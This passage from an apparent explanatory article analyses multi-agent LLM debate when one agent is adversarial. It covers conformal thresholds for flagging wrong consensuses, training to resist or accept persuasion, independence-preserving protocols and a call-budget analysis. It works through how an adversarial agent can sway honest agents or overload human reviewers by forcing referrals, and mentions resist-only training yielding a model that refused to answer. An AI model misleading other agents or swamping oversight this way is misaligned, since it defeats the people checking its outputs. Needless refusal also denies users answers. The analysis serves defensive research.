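3. It sorts these scores and picks a threshold high enough to cover 95% of them, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
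4. For a new question, it puts every answer whose own score is at or below the threshold into a set.
5. If the set contains one answer, the program acts on it. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

With 99 calibration questions, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If that score is 0.90, the set includes every answer to which the agents give an average probability of at least 10%. When one answer averages 85% and no other exceeds 8%, the set contains only that answer and the program acts on it. When two answers average 70% and 22%, the set contains both, so the program refers the question.

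If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, however badly the models judge their own confidence. This is because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee applies to the whole set, so a single answer may be right less often. It also holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a program that stops as soon as a round produces a single answer.

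After the third exchange, the method flagged 81.9% of the wrong consensuses (about 480 of 586) by returning more than one answer. It also flagged 31.9% of the right ones (about 1,095 of 3,434), so a person would review more than two right answers for every wrong one. If the program acted only on the unflagged consensuses, about 4% of the answers it acted on would be wrong, compared with nearly 15% if it acted on every consensus.

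These totals combine subjects with very different results. The last column comes from a separate run of the method, in which the program answers as soon as the set contains a single answer.

| Subject | Wrong consensuses flagged | Right consensuses flagged | Questions never narrowed to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
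| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The method separated right answers from wrong ones best in physics. In law, it referred almost everything, right or wrong, and the average set contained 6.9 of the ten options, which hardly narrows the choice. In mathematics, it let nearly all wrong consensuses through.

A much simpler rule, referring every question on which the top answer's average probability was below 0.95, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a list of the answers that remain plausible. Both methods require the full debate first, which takes 12 calls per question for three agents.

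Extra rounds can make this kind of checking harder. When Wang and colleagues raised the target from 95% to 99%, the sets grew from round to round and often approached the full ten options. Debate made the agents more confident even when they were wrong, so they sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability. Covering those cases meant raising the threshold until the sets included nearly every answer.

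Wang and colleagues did not include an adversary, but their thresholds can be used to work out how an adversary might affect the result. For mathematics after the third exchange, an answer needed an average probability of at least 26% to enter the set. Suppose an adversary gives its wrong answer 100%, while two honest agents each give the right answer 95% and the adversary's answer 5%. The averages are 63% for the right answer and 37% for the wrong one, so both enter the set and the question goes to a person. If one honest agent reverses its probabilities, the averages are 33% and 67%, and the question still goes to a person. If both do, the right answer's average falls to 3%, so only the wrong answer enters the set and the program acts on it.

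Referring a question to people can protect a group that the adversary has only partly persuaded. But the adversary can force a referral on almost any question just by disagreeing, until the people checking can't keep up. The 95% guarantee may also fail, because it assumes that new debates resemble the calibration debates, and they don't if the adversary arrives after calibration.

### Training models when to give way

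Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained a model to reject wrong arguments and accept right ones, so their method can affect both the first flip and lock-in.

The training data come from conversations between two small models about trivia questions. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, such as a logical argument and an emotional one, or an accepting response and a resistant one. Each reply starts a separate branch of the conversation. A reply scores one point if its answer is right, plus one for each right reply that follows from it, so a right reply followed by two right replies scores 3. Training then teaches a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives, using equal numbers of cases where it should resist and where it should accept.

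Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared this balanced training with training only to resist and training only to accept. In one test, an adversary argued for misinformation over several rounds. In another, half of the conversations pushed the model from a right answer to a wrong one and half did the opposite. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Adopted the adversary's misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
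|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The main objection to making agents stubborn is that they may also reject corrections. The resist-only model was the hardest to misinform, but it accepted only about one in seven right corrections. In a debate, if such an agent did adopt a wrong answer, it would probably keep it even while another honest agent explained the error. Balanced training gave less protection against misinformation but preserved the ability to accept corrections. The last column isn't a recovery rate, though, because the model may not have held the right answer earlier.

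Resist-only training didn't help the 70B model keep right answers in the second test, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it doubled the share of right answers the model kept, from 27.1% to 54.7%, but cut the share of corrections the model accepted from 59.2% to 19.4%.

Balanced training seems to work by making the model compare how plausible it rates the two answers. In the 8B model, the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative were alone enough to correctly predict whether it would switch in 95.9% of cases. This should help when the model can partly recognize the right answer. It offers less protection against a common misconception, which the model may rate as more plausible than the truth.

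In a team test without an adversary, an untrained 8B model paired with the 70B model averaged 71.7% accuracy. Balanced training of the 70B model raised this to 74.2% and made the result depend less on which model answered first. Tang and colleagues' later training method also rewards right final answers but penalises every change of answer, including a return to the right one.

### Keeping the agents independent

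Some protocols reduce persuasion by limiting what agents see. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested two of these with Llama 3 models. All-Agents Drafting, in which every agent writes its own solution before any exchange, raised performance by up to 3.3%. Collective Improvement, in which agents refine their solutions over several rounds but communicate less, raised it by up to 7.4%. In these tests, no agent was trying to mislead the others.

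Agents already write independent drafts in the standard debate procedure, so the first change matters mainly when agents speak in turn. The second is more relevant to extra rounds because agents still revise their answers repeatedly but are less influenced by one another. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also reports that simple changes based on diversity and confidence can make debates considerably more effective.

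Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten, on questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds and rose slightly with more agents. Neither trend was smooth, and accuracy jumped between the ninth and tenth rounds, so the direction of the trends is more reliable than their size. Extra agents also helped in the 2024 experiment with an adversary, mainly by diluting the adversary's vote.

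### How to spend nine calls

Suppose a group of two honest agents and one adversary can make nine model calls per question. Each honest agent is independently right 80% of the time and, in the worst case, gives the adversary's answer whenever it is wrong. A vote on the first answers takes three calls and is right 64% of the time, since both honest agents must be right to outvote the adversary. The group must then decide how to use the other six calls.

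It could cover two exchanges. Suppose that an agent with the right answer abandons it 10% of the time when its honest partner is right and 50% of the time when the partner is wrong, and that an agent with the wrong answer returns to the right one 20% of the time when its partner is right and 2% of the time when the partner is wrong. The vote then falls to 47%. If the agents can check arguments well, so that right agents give way 2% and 10% of the time in those two cases and wrong agents return 60% and 10% of the time, the vote rises to 85%.

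The group could instead collect nine independent answers and take a majority vote. If the adversary writes three of them, the vote is right only 66% of the time, because the adversary's share hasn't changed. If the extra calls go to fresh copies that the adversary doesn't control, the adversary writes only one of the nine, and the vote is right 94% of the time. Real copies of one model share many errors, so the true figure would be lower.

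Finally, whenever the first three answers to a question differ, it could refer that question to a check outside the group, such as a calculation, a trusted document or a person.

| Use of the budget | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Vote on three first answers | 64% |
| Two exchanges, agents easily misled | 47% |
| Two exchanges, agents check well | 85% |
| Nine answers, adversary writes three | 66% |
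| Nine answers, adversary writes one | 94% |
| Three answers, then a check that is right 90% of the time | 86% |

The check works well, but the adversary's disagreement causes 96% of the questions to be referred for checking. In an all-honest group with the same accuracy, at most 48% would be referred. Referral therefore suits questions that are easy to check, such as calculations a program can rerun, but it is a poor choice when a person has to read every case.

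For questions of fact with no easy check, the group should use its remaining model calls to collect independent answers from new copies, provided that whatever compromised the first agent can't reach them too. If the adversary acted through a document that every copy reads, more answers won't reduce its influence, and the group should instead use those calls to check the document against another source. Extra rounds are worthwhile only when tests with an adversary present have shown that these particular agents change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.
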